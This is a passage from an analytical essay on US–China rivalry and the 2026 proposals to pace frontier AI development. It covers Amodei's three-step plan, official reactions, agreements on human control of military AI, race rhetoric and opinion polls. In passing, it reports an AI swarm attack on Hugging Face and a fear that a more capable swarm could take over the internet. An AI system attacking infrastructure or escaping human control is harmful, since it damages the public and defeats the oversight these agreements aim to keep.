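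In one respect, though, these pauses are harder than a treaty, because the companies acted without any promise that others would do the same. Both now want rules that would remove that disadvantage. Amodei argued that only a law could ensure widespread compliance. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far a superintelligent system may exceed human abilities, with new safeguards required before each threshold. OpenAI also called for common standards, so that companies that take longer to test their systems don't lose out. Robert Frank recommended the same remedy for competition over antler size, and it depends on a government that can punish cheats.

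### Amodei's proposal

In September, Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* why he had come to support slowing down. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Two developments changed his mind. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, which is known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which made him fear that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He believed that even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

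He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, to check whether it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its competitors did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Their governments would help, because competition law might otherwise forbid such an agreement. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

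For the third step, Amodei ranked possible international agreements from easiest to hardest, as AP reported:

1. a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons
2. testing models for dangerous abilities before release, possibly through a global standards body
3. a speed limit on recursive self-improvement
4. a substantial slowdown of AI development as a whole, or even a pause.

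He argued that a country that slowed from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would lose little strategic advantage and might be much safer. He compared this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country able to deter an attack. This is a sensible way to look for an agreement that competitive governments could accept, since they would give up so little. The comparison is weaker on verification, because satellites could count missile silos, whereas recursive self-improvement takes place inside computers that also do permitted work.

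Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to the second step. He did not think a few powerful laboratories in one country should set the rules for everyone, especially not with an exemption from competition law.

Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the November delay. He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

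Only the first of these reasons concerns rivals, so it is the only one a treaty with good inspections could address. Even with perfect proof that China had stopped, Amodei would still have the other two reasons to continue. His disagreement with Soares is therefore mostly about how dangerous the technology is, and neither says that people are too competitive to make an agreement.

Amodei also hopes for a "race to the top", in which one company's safety practices attract recruits and customers and so push other companies to copy them. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and that those companies almost always become more interested. If he is right, competition can make companies more careful as well as more reckless. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to race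 towards superintelligence to lead the race to the top, and that its competitors then follow it in both races. The objection is strong if the best safety practices anyone has are still far from good enough.

### Replies from Washington and Beijing

In September, Donald Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown. He has since repeated his reason, telling reporters in November that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. His administration uses "super intelligence", or "SI", to mean any artificial intelligence. Trump said he was open to reasonable regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

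US House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country could not have a moratorium without losing its competitive edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought laboratories should be accountable for what they create, but he also wanted to stay ahead of China.

Trump's statement is the easiest of these to attribute to a desire for dominance, because he talks about winning and often mentions how far ahead the United States is. But a leader without that desire would also race if he believed that the winner would take everything and that the danger was small, and Trump has called the technology "almost completely good". He also said that he and Xi Jinping both wanted moderate safety regulations and would work on them together, which a leader who cared only about his lead would have little reason to offer.

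In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto presents the outcome as a contest between Trump's ambition and his pride, and jokes that Altman's reply amounted to offering Trump a Nobel Peace Prize. A treaty can also bring status, so even a highly competitive president would not necessarily reject one.

Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded that fear-mongering and confrontation would hamper efforts to govern AI. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, cited Chinese experts who treated Amodei and the American officials who opposed him as two sides of one policy to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, said that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, said Americans assume that "other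 countries will do to them what they would do to others".

State media choose their experts, so these comments are better evidence of the official line than of what Chinese leaders privately believe. Amodei had given some grounds for the distrust they express. Along with a slowdown, he wants tighter controls on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that he would not accept a slowdown that let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. A Chinese official could easily take this as an offer to stay in second place permanently.

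The terms of a freeze would matter a great deal. According to the Korea Times article, the United States has roughly 75 percent of the world's AI computing power and China has 15 percent. Freezing computing power at that level would fix a ratio of five to one, which is more lopsided than the five-to-three ratio in battleships that Japanese officers resented. A limit on what models can do might leave the two countries almost level, since Qi cites a 2026 Stanford report that found a gap of only 2.7 percent between their best models. Chinese leaders could therefore reject the first kind of freeze and accept the second without becoming any less competitive.

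Ma's prediction was partly wrong, because OpenAI paused most of its capable models later that month and Anthropic delayed its next model in November. But he was right that neither company was willing to stop for long.

People who oppose slowing down cite China, money and the technology's benefits. None of them appeals to human nature in the statements described here. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down too. Altman went further than most, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". People don't always know or admit their motives, so these statements don't prove that the speakers have no urge to dominate. But the speakers say their rivals' likely conduct stops them from slowing down, and a treaty with inspections is meant to change that conduct.

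### What the two governments have agreed

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither government conceded much, because neither wanted to let a computer start a nuclear war. The agreement included no inspections, and it is hard to see how either side could check what software the other uses in its command posts. It shows only that the two governments can agree on AI when they fear the same thing.

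The United States and China took a further step in September 2026, when Xi visited Washington. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, with the next exchange due by November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, which are nearly identical except that the Chinese one calls it an AI dialogue. The difference could cause trouble later, because if the American government applies "superintelligence" even to ordinary chatbots, negotiators will need another word for the systems that Soares wants to ban.

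Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, Bessent said the talks were meant to help the two countries prevent misunderstandings, share methods for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and warn each other of serious incidents. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that he also wanted no illusions about their differences.

Trump and Xi met there on 19 November 2026. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not act by itself in major military operations. This goes well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the agreement in any written statement released after the talks. The Chinese state news agency reported that Xi called for cooperation to keep AI "under human control",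 according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which is similar but much vaguer.

Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In late September, the American secretary of war had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

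So far, the two governments have agreed to talk, to warn each other and to keep people in charge of weapons. This restraint has not required either government to give up a capability it is known to want. We would expect this of leaders who care about staying ahead, but also of leaders who don't trust each other or don't believe the danger is great.

Modest talks can lead to stronger agreements. The Korea Times article cites the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which set no binding limits and gave governments only shared definitions and a place to compare data. Seven weeks later, scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer, and a little over two years after that, governments signed the Montreal Protocol. A channel for reporting AI incidents might similarly help lead to a stronger agreement if a serious incident occurred. But the ozone hole gave no country an advantage over another,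 whereas a government that learned of a powerful but dangerous AI system might want one of its own.

### Does talk of a race create one?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that talk of a race to superintelligence helps to bring one about. American politicians and executives say that China is racing and conclude that the United States can't afford to slow down. Chinese officials conclude from this that Washington is seeking permanent supremacy. They then put more money into AI, which the Americans take as proof that they were right. In the earlier stag hunt, a government holds back only if it is at least 69 percent sure that its rival will too. A few speeches that lowered its confidence from 75 to 60 percent would be enough to start it racing.

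The events of 2026 give this argument some support. Johnson rejected a moratorium because of China, and the Chinese experts in Global Times called the American debate evidence of a plan to hold China back. Even Amodei, who argued for a slowdown, wrote that authoritarian states must not get there first. Each statement could reasonably make the other side more suspicious.

The obvious reply is that the rivalry is real, and a president who stopped talking about a race would still have to deal with it. The United States restricts China's supply of chips because it wants to stay ahead, and Chinese generals would notice this whatever American leaders said. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Bessent says that Chinese models are being used in cyberattacks.

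Both sides of this dispute may be right, because two countries can compete in chips, weapons and exports without both trying to build a superintelligence that might kill everyone. Ó hÉigeartaigh's complaint is mainly about the second kind of race. Softer language probably wouldn't end the rivalry, but it could stop officials from assuming there is a race to superintelligence before they know whether the other side is in one. Ellingsen's experiments suggest that the language would also matter less if governments could check on each other's AI projects.

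### What the public wants

Johnson and Thayer expect governments to reflect their citizens' preferences to some extent, so public eagerness to beat China to superintelligence would support the biological argument. But surveys in the United States and Britain suggest that most people would rather go slowly.

Three of these surveys came from the AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute in the United States, and from YouGov, which polled for the British campaign group ControlAI. In China, the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence in Beijing asked about the six-month pause that an open letter proposed in March 2023.

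| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | 1,001 American voters | Slow down or speed up AI development? | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Outlaw the development of AI smarter than humans? | 60% in favour |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 American adults | When, if ever, should superhuman AI be developed? | 64% not until proven safe and controllable, or never |
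| Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, 2023 | 566 people in China | Pause systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months? | About 27% in favour |

The Western results probably overstate the demand for a ban. The groups behind all three surveys want stricter limits on AI, and few people have thought much about superintelligence before a pollster asks. People can easily favour slowing down when the question mentions no drawbacks. But all four surveys predate the incidents of 2026, which may have made people more worried.

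The Chinese survey did not use a representative sample, so its 27 percent figure is not a reliable estimate of national opinion. More than 90 percent of the same respondents wanted every large model used in public services to follow rules on ethics and safety, which suggests that they objected to stopping, not to regulation. Chinese people do seem more optimistic about AI in general. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of respondents in China said products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the United States. Ipsos's online respondents in China are more urban and better educated than the general population, so the real gap may be smaller.

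These differences are hard to reconcile with the idea that an inherited drive determines what people want from AI, since Americans and Chinese share an evolutionary history. But public opinion has a limited effect on policy. The American government has opposed a slowdown even though most Americans told pollsters they wanted one, and Chinese citizens can't vote their leaders out of office.

A few politicians have begun to call for the measures described in the surveys. In November 2026, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and "ban artificial superintelligence", according to VOA. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine people staying in control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are.

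In the polls in the table, pollsters did not ask whether people would still want to slow AI development if a rival country carried on, or whether they would accept foreign inspectors in their own country's data centres. A voter who wants AI development to slow down might refuse to let China pull ahead, and another who likes AI might support a treaty that bound both countries equally. Pollsters would learn more about support for a treaty by asking the same question in both countries and stating what the other side had agreed to do.
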